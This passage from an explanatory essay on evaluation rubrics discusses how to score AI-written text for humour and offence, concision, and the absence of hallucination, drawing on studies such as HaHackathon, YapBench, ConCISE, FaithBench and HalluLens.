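The violation can be physical, social, linguistic or moral. Tickling, for instance, is a mock attack by someone the victim trusts. A violation can seem benign because another norm permits it, because the person cares little about the violated norm, or because the event feels distant.

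McGraw and Warren tested the theory on stories about immoral behaviour. In one, a dying father tells his son to do whatever he wishes with the father's ashes. The son buries them in one version and snorts them in the other. Sixty-six people read four such pairs of stories. They reported laughing at 44% of the immoral versions and 5% of the harmless ones. In a second experiment, an assistant watched 73 other people read one version of the ashes story. Of those who could see the son's behaviour as both wrong and not wrong, 44% smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of the rest.

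In another experiment, people read about a church that raffled off a Hummer SUV to attract members. The story amused 92% of those who never went to church and 62% of those who did, although about two-thirds of each group also felt disgusted. These percentages are rough because there were only 39 readers. Still, 69% of the non-churchgoers reported both feelings, and a single scale from "offensive" to "funny" would have forced them to misreport one, which is a good reason to ask about funniness and offensiveness separately.

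The theory also predicts that a joke can fail because it has too little threat, as well as too much. McGraw, Warren and colleagues (2012), in *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?*, tested this by varying how bad an event was and how close it felt. When 87 students were asked which would be funnier, 99% chose being hit by a car five years ago over being hit by one yesterday, but only 18% chose the older accident when it was a stubbed toe. In another experiment, a woman discovered that she had unknowingly given money to charity by text message. Students found a $1,880 loss funnier when they imagined her as a stranger than as a friend (2.65 against 2.18 on a scale from 0 to 5), but a $50 loss funnier when they imagined her as a friend (2.69 against 2.00).

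If this is right, we can't describe how funny people find a joke with a rule that subtracts a fixed amount of humour for each point of offence. "The coffee machine is out of order" isn't funny because it contains no violation. "Citing burnout" adds a small violation, and adding Dave makes it a large one for anyone who likes him. A visitor who has never met Dave may laugh more than his friends do, so a rubric needs to specify both the audience's taste in comedy and its relation to the joke's target.

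The theory doesn't settle the philosophers' dispute, because each side can use one of its conditions. *Beyond a Joke*, a philosophical defence of moralism, explicitly borrows the theory's claim that people can't be amused by what they don't see as benign, and argues that immorality therefore lowers funniness. An immoralist can reply that amusement also requires a violation. The theory as a whole fits pluralism best.

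### Objections to the theory

McGraw and Warren said that their three conditions were necessary and sufficient for humour. In *Are Benign Violations Necessary for Humor?*, Earleywine and Mankoff tested whether they were necessary, using jokes that hardly anyone would call wrong. They had 487 students rate eight items from 0 to 3 for how funny, how "wrong" and how "not wrong" each was. Four items were McGraw and Warren's stories. The others included a pun about an atom that thinks it has lost an electron and, when asked if it is sure, answers, "Yes, I'm positive!"

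The pun was the funniest of the eight, at 1.49 out of 3, and the least wrong, at 0.07. The 461 students who gave it a zero for wrongness rated it 1.51 for funniness, but gave the four immoral stories an average of only 0.64. Earleywine and Mankoff conclude that a benign violation is sufficient for humour but not necessary. Even "sufficient" may be an overstatement, because students who saw something both wrong and not wrong in a story about a mother who pockets the tips at a wedding rated it only 0.74 for funniness, though they found it funnier than the other students did.

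McGraw and Warren can answer that a pun violates a convention of language, which students wouldn't call "wrong". That saves the theory but makes it less informative, because if every odd use of a word is a violation, the theory amounts to little more than the claim that jokes contain something unexpected. In *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not*, Warren and McGraw (2016) make a similar complaint about incongruity theory. They argue that scholars have defined incongruity in at least four ways, and that incongruity alone doesn't separate funny experiences from unfunny ones.

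The folklorist Elliott Oring objects to giving threat any role in humour. According to a review by Parkin, he sees humour as an intellectual activity that emotion can enhance but doesn't create. The atom pun supports his view, but the church raffle is easier to explain with McGraw and Warren's theory. A rubric author doesn't need to choose between the theories, but shouldn't use "contains a benign violation" as a humour criterion, because the pun would fail it or, if the criterion is read broadly, nearly everything would pass.

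### The HaHackathon ratings

A much larger set of ratings shows how often humour and offence occur together. In *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) describe HaHackathon, a competition to build programs that predict reactions to jokes. About 20 American native speakers of English, five from each of four age groups, rated each of 10,000 short texts. Of these, 8,000 were tweets from humorous and serious accounts. The other 2,000 came from a collection of short jokes on Kaggle, and all mentioned a frequent target of hate speech, such as women or a religious minority. In half of these jokes, the target was the butt of the joke.

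| Quality | Question | What raters were to consider | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous intent | "Is the intention of this text to be humorous?" | Signs such as a punchline or absurd content, not their own amusement | Yes or no |
| Funniness | How funny is it? (only after a yes) | Their own reaction | 1 to 5, or "I don't get it" |
| General offence | "Is this text generally offensive?" | Whether it targets people merely for belonging to a group, or would probably offend many people | No, or yes and 1 to 5 |
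| Personal offence | "Is this text personally offensive?" | Whether they took offence for themselves or on someone else's behalf | No, or yes and 1 to 5 |

Meaney and colleagues discarded 301 of 2,364 rating sessions because the rater had marked fewer than 60% of the Kaggle jokes as intended to be humorous. These raters were presumably judging whether the jokes were funny instead. The general-offence question combines two tests, whether a joke targets a group and whether it upsets many people. A joke can target a group that few readers care about, or upset many people without targeting anyone, so a rubric would do better to ask about each separately.

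Raters agreed well on intent (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74), moderately on general offence (0.52) and very little on funniness (0.12). The mix of texts probably raised agreement on offence, because more than 60% of the tweets offended almost nobody and were easy to tell apart from jokes chosen for their targets.

In *Don't Take it Personally* (2022), Meaney, Wilson and colleagues later analysed 121,622 ratings of the 6,918 texts that raters had taken as jokes. General and personal offence correlated at 0.60, so they overlap but aren't interchangeable. Funniness had a rank correlation of −0.19 with personal offence and −0.13 with general offence, which means that general offence accounts for under 2% of the variation in how jokes rank for funniness. A rater's humour score therefore can't replace an offence score.

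That figure doesn't generalise to all jokes, however. In the original paper, Meaney and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.42 for the Kaggle jokes and −0.03 for the tweets, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The link is much stronger in a set with plenty of offensive material. A weak overall correlation also fits both amoralism and pluralism, because if offence spoils some jokes and improves others, the effects would nearly cancel out.

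The first paper says that offence ratings covered every text, but the second says that raters answered the offence questions only after calling a text humorous. This difference matters to anyone reusing the questions, because under the second procedure a rater who sees an insult but no joke cannot report the insult.

### What averages hide

Both general and personal offence went with lower humour ratings among women, but only personal offence did among men, for whom general offence had almost no relation to funniness. Women also gave somewhat lower humour ratings and higher offence ratings overall. When Meaney and colleagues compared men's and women's average scores for each text, men's score was higher in 53% of pairs for humour, 47% for general offence and 41% for personal offence. The first two gaps are small, so a rater's gender is a poor guide to whether they will like a particular joke.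 Men and women did not differ significantly in recognising that a text was a joke, but women chose "I don't get it" more often, in 7.4% of their ratings of the Kaggle jokes compared with 5.8% for men.

The negative link between humour and offence also grew steadily stronger from the youngest age group to the oldest. Raters aged 26 to 40 gave the highest humour scores, while those aged 56 to 70 were the most likely to miss a joke and to give the top score for general offence. Meaney and colleagues point out that this contradicts the popular idea of an easily offended younger generation. They couldn't properly test age and gender together because splitting 20 raters into eight groups left only two or three in each.

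Individual jokes can run against the general pattern. Women rated a joke about two condoms passing a gay bar 2.6 for humour and 0.85 for general offence, while men rated it 1.6 and 2.4. If a rubric failed any joke with an offence score above 2, this one would pass on women's ratings and fail on men's. It would also pass on the average of the two groups, about 1.6, which doesn't show that they disagreed. Men and women both rated a joke in which a Jewish pirate learns of his wife's death and says "Argh, shiva me timbers" (shiva is the Jewish week of mourning) 1.6 for humour, but men rated it 2.1 for offence and women 1.0.

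Averages also don't show whether the people who laughed were the ones who took offence. Suppose ten raters all give one joke 3 for humour and 2 for offence. Five of them give another joke 5 and 0, and the other five give it 1 and 4. Both jokes average 3 and 2, but everyone found the first mildly amusing and mildly rude, while half the raters found the second very funny and the other half found it offensive and not very funny. Reporting the share of raters who gave a high offence score would show the difference. Such splits are hard to predict from the text. In the 2021 competition, the winning entry correctly predicted whether a joke's humour ratings would vary more than usual 49% of the time.

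### Definitions and examples in ExPUNations

Raters notice when the two qualities lack definitions. *ExPUNations* (Sun, Narayan-Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 1,999 texts, mostly puns, each labelled by five of a team of ten full-time annotators. In three pilot rounds, the annotators mostly asked for fuller definitions and examples of highly subjective criteria such as "funniness" and "offensiveness". Sun and colleagues also added a question about whether the rater had understood the text, so that a low funniness score would not be confused with a failure to understand the joke.

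The final guidelines give an example for funniness ratings of 1, 3 and 5. A 5 is a joke that the rater finds humorous and might want to share, such as the one about a person who swallowed food colouring and feels "like I've dyed a little inside". The guidance on offence is much less detailed. The definition covers text that is racist, biased against marginalised groups or "generally offensive", which is circular, and every example is rated 0 for offence, so annotators never saw where offensiveness began.

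Agreement with the majority was correspondingly worse for offence, with an average kappa of 0.16 against 0.41 for funniness. Missing examples may explain part of the gap, but so may the rarity of offensive texts. Only 65 of the 1,999 texts were offensive to most annotators, and kappa tends to be low when one answer is that rare. Rank correlation between pairs of annotators was slightly higher for offence than for funniness (0.34 against 0.30).

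The order of the questions may also bias the humour scores. Annotators who marked a text as offensive could skip the remaining questions, including the one about funniness, and Sun and colleagues left blanks out of the average. An offensive joke's humour score may therefore come mainly from people who didn't find it offensive. *CleanComedy* (2024), a collection of jokes in two languages, avoids this by having five volunteers rate each joke's funniness from 1 to 5 and say separately whether it is inappropriate. It also includes the individual scores with the raters' age and gender, so users can check for disagreements that an average hides.

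### Combining the two scores

A rubric that scores humour and offence separately can subtract the offence score from the humour score, fail any joke above an offence limit, or report both scores. Suppose joke A scores 5 for humour and 4 for offence, and joke B scores 3 and 0.

| Rule | Joke A | Joke B | Better joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour − 0.25 × offence | 4 | 3 | A |
| Humour − 0.5 × offence | 3 | 3 | Tie |
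| Humour − 1 × offence | 1 | 3 | B |
| Fail if offence is above 4 | 5 | 3 | A |
| Fail if offence is above 3 | Fails | 3 | B |
| Report both | 5 and 4 | 3 and 0 | The reader decides |

With a weight of w on offence, joke A gets 5 − 4w and joke B gets 3, so A wins only if w is below 0.5. At 0.5, two points of offence cancel out one point of humour. An author who subtracts the offence score from the humour score without mentioning a weight is using a weight of 1.

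The scales also affect the rate. If humour runs from 1 to 5 and offence from 0 to 5, converting both to a range from 0 to 1 gives joke A 1 for humour and 0.8 for offence, and joke B 0.5 and 0. Joke A now wins whenever w is below 0.625. With the same ratings, a weight of 0.6 therefore picks B on the original scales and A on the converted ones.

Subtraction also penalises offence twice when raters have already lowered a joke's humour score because it offended them. If that lowers A's humour score by one point, its total is 4 − 4w, and it beats B only if w is below 0.25. A judge trained to avoid harmful content might mark offensive jokes down for humour more than people do. One way to check is to have it score HaHackathon's Kaggle jokes for both humour and offence. If the correlation between its two sets of scores is far more negative than the −0.42 for human raters, it is probably treating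 offence as a lack of humour.

The result isn't certain, though, because the models that played Cards Against Humanity didn't tend to avoid crude jokes. A useful test case is a joke that only looks offensive. One in the HaHackathon set asks why black people eat fried chicken and answers that it tastes good. The best programs in the competition predicted high offence scores for jokes of this kind, but the human ratings were lower. Those programs were far weaker than current judges, but any judge that reacts to the topic and misses the punchline will make the same mistake.

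An offence limit suits faults that no amount of humour excuses, like the insults in the lamp shop's replies. But offence below the limit doesn't lower the score, so with a limit of 3, a joke rated 2.9 keeps its full score and one rated 3.1 gets nothing. The rubric writer also has to say whose offence counts. For the kitchen notice, a limit on the office's average offence score would allow the joke about Dave, since only Dave and his friends object. A limit on the highest personal-offence score would block it, but would also let one touchy colleague veto every joke.

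Reporting both scores avoids these choices and is the best default for evaluation. It can still rule out some jokes, since a joke that scores 3 for humour and 4 for offence is worse than A on humour and worse than B on offence. But a developer who trains a model with a single reward has to combine the two scores, and should publish the weight or limit with the result.

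## Scoring concision

A word limit measures length, which is not the same as concision, though being able to count words makes concision look easier to grade than humour or offence. The coffee notice passed its concision check with 30 words, under the limit of 35. This 31-word version would also pass, even though it gives the same news four times: "The coffee machine is broken. It is not working. Because it is broken, please do not use the coffee machine, as it does not work. A technician is coming on Thursday."

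### Words that do no work

A text is concise if every word is useful to a stated reader for a stated purpose. To test a phrase, a grader can delete it and ask whether that reader would now understand or do anything less well. If not, the phrase is unnecessary.

| Quality | Question | Where it differs from concision |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Is the text short? | A short text can be all filler, and a long one can have none |
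| Completeness | Is everything the reader needs there? | A text can omit a necessary step without wasting a word |
| Density | How much information is there per word? | Facts the reader has no use for raise density but are still waste |
| Simplicity | Are the words and sentences easy? | A beginner may need extra words to explain a technical term |

Suppose a colleague asks a model how to descale the coffee machine. "Use a suitable product and follow the instructions carefully" is brief but not concise, because the colleague would know just as much without it. A 200-word answer is concise if the colleague has to carry out every step in it.

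A warning not to mix the descaler with bleach is a harder case, because hardly anyone would. It is still worth including, since the mixture can give off chlorine gas and the warning takes only one sentence. "Always consult a professional" prevents no harm, because nobody needs a professional to descale a coffee machine. A grader should therefore judge a caveat by the harm it could prevent as well as by how many readers need it.

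A concision criterion has to specify the reader, because readers need different amounts of detail. A technician who services these machines needs only "run the descaling cycle, then rinse twice", so most of the 200-word answer is waste for them.

"Fill the tank with descaler and run a cycle" has no wasted words, but it leaves out rinsing, so the next person to make coffee will drink descaler. Under many definitions, this answer is not concise. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol et al., 2025) describes concision as giving the shortest answer that still covers the necessary content. That is closer to ordinary usage, but it combines two requirements in one score, so a rubric should score completeness separately.

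### Excess characters in YapBench

Graders can identify only extreme cases of verbosity from length alone. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 12 models with reference answers on five sets of questions. For questions about tweets, the reference answers averaged 4 tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-4o-mini's averaged 23 and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini's averaged 1,672. Phi-3-mini's answers are clearly too long, but the extra tokens in GPT-4o-mini's could be padding or could make a useful full sentence. A grader can't tell which without knowing how long the answer needed to be.

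Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, supply that figure. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a short reply is clearly enough: 60 empty or unclear messages such as "42" or "help", 126 simple factual questions, and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. The score is the excess over that answer in characters:

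YapScore = max(0, length of reply − length of minimal answer)

In one YapScore example, a user asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, and the minimal answer is "0". A wordy reply adds the Fahrenheit figure, mentions standard atmospheric pressure, and notes that impurities can shift the freezing point. This reply is listed as 147 characters long, so its YapScore is 147 − 1 = 146.

A model's overall index is the average of its median scores in the three categories. GPT-5 had the lowest median of all 76 models on factual questions (8.5) and a low median on code (21), but its median on unclear messages was 272.5. Its index is (8.5 + 21 + 272.5) / 3 = 100.7, which doesn't show that it is terse except when the user's message is unclear. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest index (22.7), and GLM-4.5 had the highest (1,427).

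The scores depend on the quality of the minimal answers. In another of the paper's examples, which asks nearly the same question about water, the minimal answer is "0°C". By the standard of the first example, that answer is two characters too long. The difference hardly matters here, but it would grow with longer tasks. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. This makes the benchmark more reliable, but it also removes the prompts on which concision is hard to judge. No single minimal answer to the descaling question, for example, would suit both the colleague and the technician.

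YapBench also doesn't check correctness, because Borisov and colleagues chose questions that almost any model can answer. A model that named Saturn as the largest planet would get a perfect 0, since "Saturn" is shorter than "Jupiter". Surplus text of a given length raises the YapScore by the same amount whether it is true or false. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then wrongly added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, has a larger diameter.

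### What the extra text contains

A grader can sort surplus text by type instead of measuring how much there is. Poddar and colleagues assigned each stretch of text in 500 replies from ten models to one of six categories.

| Category | Example or description | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", when asked for the capital of France | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | Paris is a centre of art and culture | 21% |
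| Irrelevant information | Unrelated text, or the same pattern over and over | 18% |
| Explanation | The steps that led to the answer | 11.5% |
| Conversational enhancement | "I hope that helps!" | 5.2% |
| Redundant information | A closing summary of what came before | about 2% (the remainder) |

Classifying the text shows an author what to fix, which a character count can't. Politeness and repetition, the usual targets of complaints about chatbots, together made up less than 8% of the text. Cutting every reply at a fixed length is a bad idea because about 19% of the replies didn't begin with the answer.

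But text in one of these categories isn't necessarily waste. A detail about Paris's art scene may help someone planning a holiday but not someone doing a crossword, yet it is labelled "helpful" in both cases. A rubric could allow explanations for beginners and penalise them for experts. Redundancy is the only category nearly every reader could do without, but the two annotators disagreed about it most, because answers, extra facts and restatements were often mixed together. The shares are also dated. The models came from 2023 and 2024, and the Phi-3 models in particular produced a lot of irrelevant text, so 18% is probably too high for current models.

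### Compressing the answer with ConCISE

Minimal answers take work to write, and an office that gets new questions every day won't have them. Ghafari and colleagues designed ConCISE to score concision without them. A model produces three shorter versions of the answer: a paraphrased summary, a selection of the most relevant sentences, and a copy with every word it classifies as unnecessary deleted. The score is the average reduction in length. If a 100-word answer shrinks to 70, 80 and 60 words, the average reduction is 30%.

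It isn't clear which of those two figures is the score. The paper's definitions of the terms in the formula give 0.3, the share lost, so a high score would mean a padded answer. But the scores rose with human ratings on a scale where 5 meant "very concise", which suggests the score is 0.7. Anyone who reuses the metric should first settle whether a high score means a concise answer or a padded one.

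Ghafari and colleagues tested ConCISE on answers based on 50 Wikipedia pages and on padded versions of those answers written by GPT-4o. Three people rated the answers' concision from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between their ratings and ConCISE's scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, depending on which model did the shortening. When a model scored each answer's concision directly from 0 to 10, the correlation was −0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. When people chose the more concise of two answers, ConCISE agreed with them 90% to 94% of the time. A model asked to make the same choice directly agreed 39% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

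The comparison is evidence against direct questions, but it doesn't prove that ConCISE works well. GPT-4o was instructed to make the padded versions notably longer, so picking the shorter answer might have worked as well as ConCISE. The paper doesn't report a plain word count as a baseline.

ConCISE also measures waste against what the answer already contains instead of what the reader needs. Each shortened version is supposed to keep the meaning and every name and date. When Borisov and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 who discovered penicillin, its answer also covered Howard Florey, Ernst Chain, experiments on mice and the 1945 Nobel Prize. A shortened version would have to keep all those names and dates, so a tightly written essay could score well on a question that needs two words, "Alexander Fleming". The empty advice about descaling would also score well, because there is so little of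 it to remove. Ghafari and colleagues, who work at a bank, acknowledge part of the problem when they note that a regulatory disclosure can look redundant but still be essential.

### An anchored scale for concision

A scale with written anchors lets the grader take the reader into account. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave ten raters with graduate training in science or engineering a scale from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 3 were for answers "excessively padded, repetitive, or filled with filler phrases", and 8 to 10 for answers in which every sentence contributes. The researchers also told the raters that a "short response that says little is empty, not concise" and that a long response full of useful content isn't verbose.

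The warning mattered because the experiment produced many short answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues asked models to explain topics such as vaccines and encryption under trivial restrictions, for instance without commas. The models could have written the same explanations with different punctuation, but they wrote much shorter ones. Llama 3.1 8B's answers fell from 685 tokens to 297 without commas. Across all the restrictions, raters scored the restricted answers lower for concision than the longer originals, by 15% for Llama, 5.5% for Mistral and 27% for Qwen.

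So the raters weren't rewarding brevity, but they may have overcorrected. Qwen's restricted answers kept 38% of the original claims in 27% of the original length, yet their concision scores fell the most, even though they made more claims per word. This evidence is tentative, because the claim counts come from only eight prompts and GPT-4o did the matching. But the raters seem to have marked the answers down for missing content, although coverage and comprehensiveness had their own scores. The warning may have encouraged this, because "says little" describes a lack of content. An author who wants separate scores could instead write: "Do not raise this score because the answer is short, or lower it because something is missing."

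The completeness score then has to penalise what a short answer leaves out, but a judge that sees one answer at a time may miss the omissions. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answers individually, the restrictions appeared to lower quality by 3.5%. When it compared each restricted answer with the original, comprehensiveness fell by 23.4%. The two prompts covered somewhat different qualities, which may explain part of the gap, but a list of required points would still be a sensible addition to any rubric that rewards concision.

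### A verbosity scale read backwards

On Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' "Verbosity (inverse)" scale, a high score meant little verbosity. If a rubric leaves out the word "inverse", readers may not know whether 4 out of 4 for verbosity is good or bad.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) encountered this question in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* while studying whether a judge's description of its own behaviour can help someone improve a rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the rubric over five rounds. In each round, a judge graded ten answers, and Opus received either the judge's account of how it had graded them or the judge's scores alongside the correct labels from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. The deliberately bad starting rubric asked for a "verbosity" score from 0 to 4, but its six criteria described a helpful answer, and the prompt defined the scale only as 0 for worst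 and 4 for best.

One judge was a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that the team had trained to predict its own outputs. In its first report, it stated that 4 meant "very concise" and that it had been wrong to give long answers high scores. But the report's example labels included a 1 for a short answer and a 2 for a long list, so Opus concluded that the judge had the scale backwards. Opus then wrote a new rubric in which a higher score meant more verbose, with an instruction not to invert the scale. After later revisions, the mean squared error on 75 other answers was 0.61, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.8 points.

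In a second run, Opus worked with the same judge but without its reports. In the last round, Opus saw that the judge had given an answer a 4 for being the "most verbose". This time Opus treated this as a mistake and told the judge to score padded answers low. The error was 2.80, a typical miss of about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Zeng and colleagues say that Opus spotted the inversion too late. A simpler explanation is that the final rubric scored answers in the opposite direction from the one that had worked.

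Across the runs, a 4 for "verbosity" had at least four meanings:

| What 4 meant | Where this reading appeared | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| Very concise | The trained judge's report | 4 |
| Extremely verbose | Opus's rubric after it rejected that report | None stated |
| Far too long, with 0 as far too short | Opus's rubric for an untrained judge | 2 |
| Exactly the right length | An early rubric in the run without reports | 4 |

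These transcripts cover one quality and one random seed, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. The error of 0.61 may also make the rubric look more accurate than it is. Nearly all the labels were 1 or 2, and the judge had to choose 2 when unsure, so some of the improvement may come from guessing the usual answer. In any case, the remedy takes little work. An author can name the criterion after the desirable end of the scale, describe both ends, and have the judge grade one padded and one concise answer before it grades anything else.

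### The preference for longer answers

A judge with a clear scale may still favour long answers. Borisov and colleagues trace the early evidence. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that reward models, which score replies during training, could learn to score longer replies higher even when the extra text didn't help. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality. In 2024, Chiang and Lee found that GPT-4 sometimes preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one.

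This was a problem for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline's, because a developer could climb the ranking by making a model wordier. Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version in 2024. In simplified form, they fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + b × d))

Here q is the difference in quality, d is the difference in length, and b is the weight the judge gives to length. Setting d to 0 estimates how often the chatbot would have won with answers of equal length. With made-up values of 0.2 for q and 0.6 for b × d, the chatbot wins 69% of comparisons before the correction and 55% after it. The corrected rankings agreed better with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers.

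The correction assumes that length deserves no credit. Hu and colleagues objected in 2024 that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, and they proposed comparing answers of similar length instead. A preference for length is a bias only when the extra words don't help the reader. In the experiment with banned commas, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the longer, unrestricted answers in 72% to 100% of pairs. But the shorter answers had lost half of the original claims, and human raters also found them less helpful, so the models' preference need not reflect a length bias.

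Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that judges' bias toward wordy answers has persisted despite the correction. In 2025, Tripathi and colleagues changed judges' preferences using wordiness, among other features. The judge in Ghafari and colleagues' test may have had the same weakness, since it picked the more concise answer only 39% of the time. The evidence that chatbots are getting wordier is weak. Among 57 models, Borisov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between release date and excess length, which could easily be due to chance.

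None of these studies isolates the effect of length on the strongest judges of late 2026, so rubric authors should test their own judges. They can pad a set of answers with sentences that add nothing and have the judge score both versions. The accuracy scores should stay the same, and the concision scores should fall.

### Brevity and factual errors

Telling wordy models to be brief can make them less accurate. *Phare* (2025) describes a benchmark in English, French and Spanish from the testing company Giskard. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) presents the benchmark's first results, for models from eight AI labs. Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the models less factually reliable. In the worst cases, resistance to hallucination fell by 20%, according to the passage quoted by the news site DIGIT.

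One plausible reason is that correcting a false assumption usually takes more words than accepting it. A model asked to explain in one sentence how Einstein overcame failing maths at school can write a fluent sentence about perseverance, but "He never failed maths" is shorter. The one-sentence limit makes the error more likely but not unavoidable. A concise answer, in the sense used here, would avoid it, because a reader who wants the truth has no use for the words about perseverance.

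The comma experiment suggests that restrictions on form can affect accuracy even when they don't mention length. Raters scored the restricted answers 6% to 22% lower for correctness. When the models wrote a full answer first and then rewrote it under the restriction, Llama and Mistral recovered more than 90% of the original length, but Qwen recovered only 59%. A model asked to be brief might also do better by writing a full answer and then cutting it, though the experiment didn't test brevity instructions or measure factual errors after the rewrite.

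Two other studies seem to favour short answers. Poddar and colleagues found that asking for only the minimal answer cut length by up to 88% and improved quality. However, they measured quality by word overlap with mostly short reference answers, which penalises extra words whether or not they are true. In *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) found that 14 models performed much worse when their answers were verbose than when they were concise. The verbose answers also came with greater uncertainty, so the researchers compare the habit to how people hesitate and ramble when unsure.

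That finding is compatible with Giskard's. A student who doesn't know the answer may waffle, and telling the student to write less won't supply the missing knowledge. Verbosity can therefore be a warning sign of an error even if asking for brevity doesn't prevent the error. Zhang and colleagues used it this way, replacing one model's verbose answers with another model's. On one dataset, this reduced a Mistral model's share of verbose answers from 64% to 16%.

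A rubric that rewards concision should include a separate check for accuracy, and a reply that fails this check should get no points for being short. Otherwise a model in training could gain points by leaving out a sentence that corrects the user. Long replies need the same check because each additional claim could be wrong.

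## Scoring the absence of hallucination

Two graders who know the facts can still disagree about whether a detail is a hallucination, even though accuracy seems easier to score than humour. The coffee notice says the technician will come at 9 a.m. on Thursday, but the manager's note gave only the day. If the technician does arrive at nine, one grader will pass the detail because it is true, and the other will fail it because the model couldn't have known the time.

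### Four faults with one name

The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) counts factual errors, fabrications and "unjustifiably confident outputs" as hallucinations. Researchers who study summaries also use the word for anything the source doesn't support. A rubric should list these as separate faults, because a grader needs different evidence for each.

The table applies them to three details that a notice might contain. "9 a.m." is true but missing from the note. "No machine coffee on Wednesday" is a reasonable inference from the note. "Thursday" is copied faithfully from the note but is wrong, because the repair firm has booked Friday.

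| Fault | Evidence the grader needs | "9 a.m." | "No machine coffee on Wednesday" | "Thursday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness to the source | The manager's note | Fault | Depends on which inferences the rubric allows | No fault |
| Factual error | The repair firm's diary | No fault | No fault, unless someone fixes the machine early | Fault |
| Invented reference | A catalogue, then the work itself | No fault | No fault | No fault |
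| Unjustified confidence | Whatever the model had to go on | Fault | No fault | No fault |

None of these details involves a citation, so the third row needs its own example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes three chatbots answering a question about the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different, plausible title, and all three were wrong. A catalogue search exposes an invented title in seconds. But a real work can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, so a rubric needs separate checks for whether the work exists and whether it supports the claim.

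Unjustified confidence is the hardest fault to see in a single reply, because a lucky guess looks the same as knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If one had happened to be right, a fact-checker who saw only that reply would have passed it.

### True but hallucinated

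*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) separates hallucination from factual error. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or input. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024, but it isn't a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination even though the games were held there, because it contradicts the document.

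The distinction helps developers because the remedies differ. Search results can correct outdated knowledge, while a model that invents things needs training to abstain, either by declining to answer or by stating that it lacks the information. The distinction is less useful to a grader, who usually can't inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues address this by assuming that the data include Wikipedia, and by asking about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop they made up. Their definition also doesn't count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A myth from one bad web page would therefore pass, even though it could still mislead users.

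*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows an earlier definition of "extrinsic" hallucination as inconsistency with the training data. In earlier work on summaries, the term meant a statement that the source neither confirms nor contradicts, whether or not it was true. A rubric that forbids "extrinsic hallucinations" is therefore ambiguous unless it defines the term.

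### Grey areas in summaries

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, looked only at faithfulness and still found plenty of room for disagreement. They collected 660 summaries by ten models, concentrating on passages where automatic detectors had contradicted one another. Eleven annotators marked suspicious stretches of text with one of three labels:

- unwanted: clearly a hallucination, and not an acceptable one;
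- benign: clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader accepts or welcomes it;
- questionable: people may reasonably differ about whether it is a hallucination.

Annotators agreed fairly well when choosing between "unwanted" hallucination and none, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. Alpha fell to 0.68 when benign cases counted as acceptable, and to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. Before the annotators discussed their differences, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, partly because even specialists overlooked hallucinations.

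The choice of labels also changes how the models rank. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten, with hallucinations in 49% of its summaries. Counting all three labels raised its rate to 84% and moved it to a tie for seventh. It often added true background that the passage lacked, which some users want and others forbid. The passages were deliberately difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models hallucinate in ordinary summaries.

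"Benign" depends on what a reader would welcome, which brings back the question of taste that a faithfulness check was supposed to avoid. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, instead classify sentences by where their support comes from. A sentence is "out-dependent" if the document alone doesn't imply it but the document plus outside knowledge does. In one of their examples, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary credits him with six Masters titles. This is a paraphrase to anyone who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but it looks unsupported to other readers. Annotators had to link to a reliable web page before using the label, so another person could check their decision.

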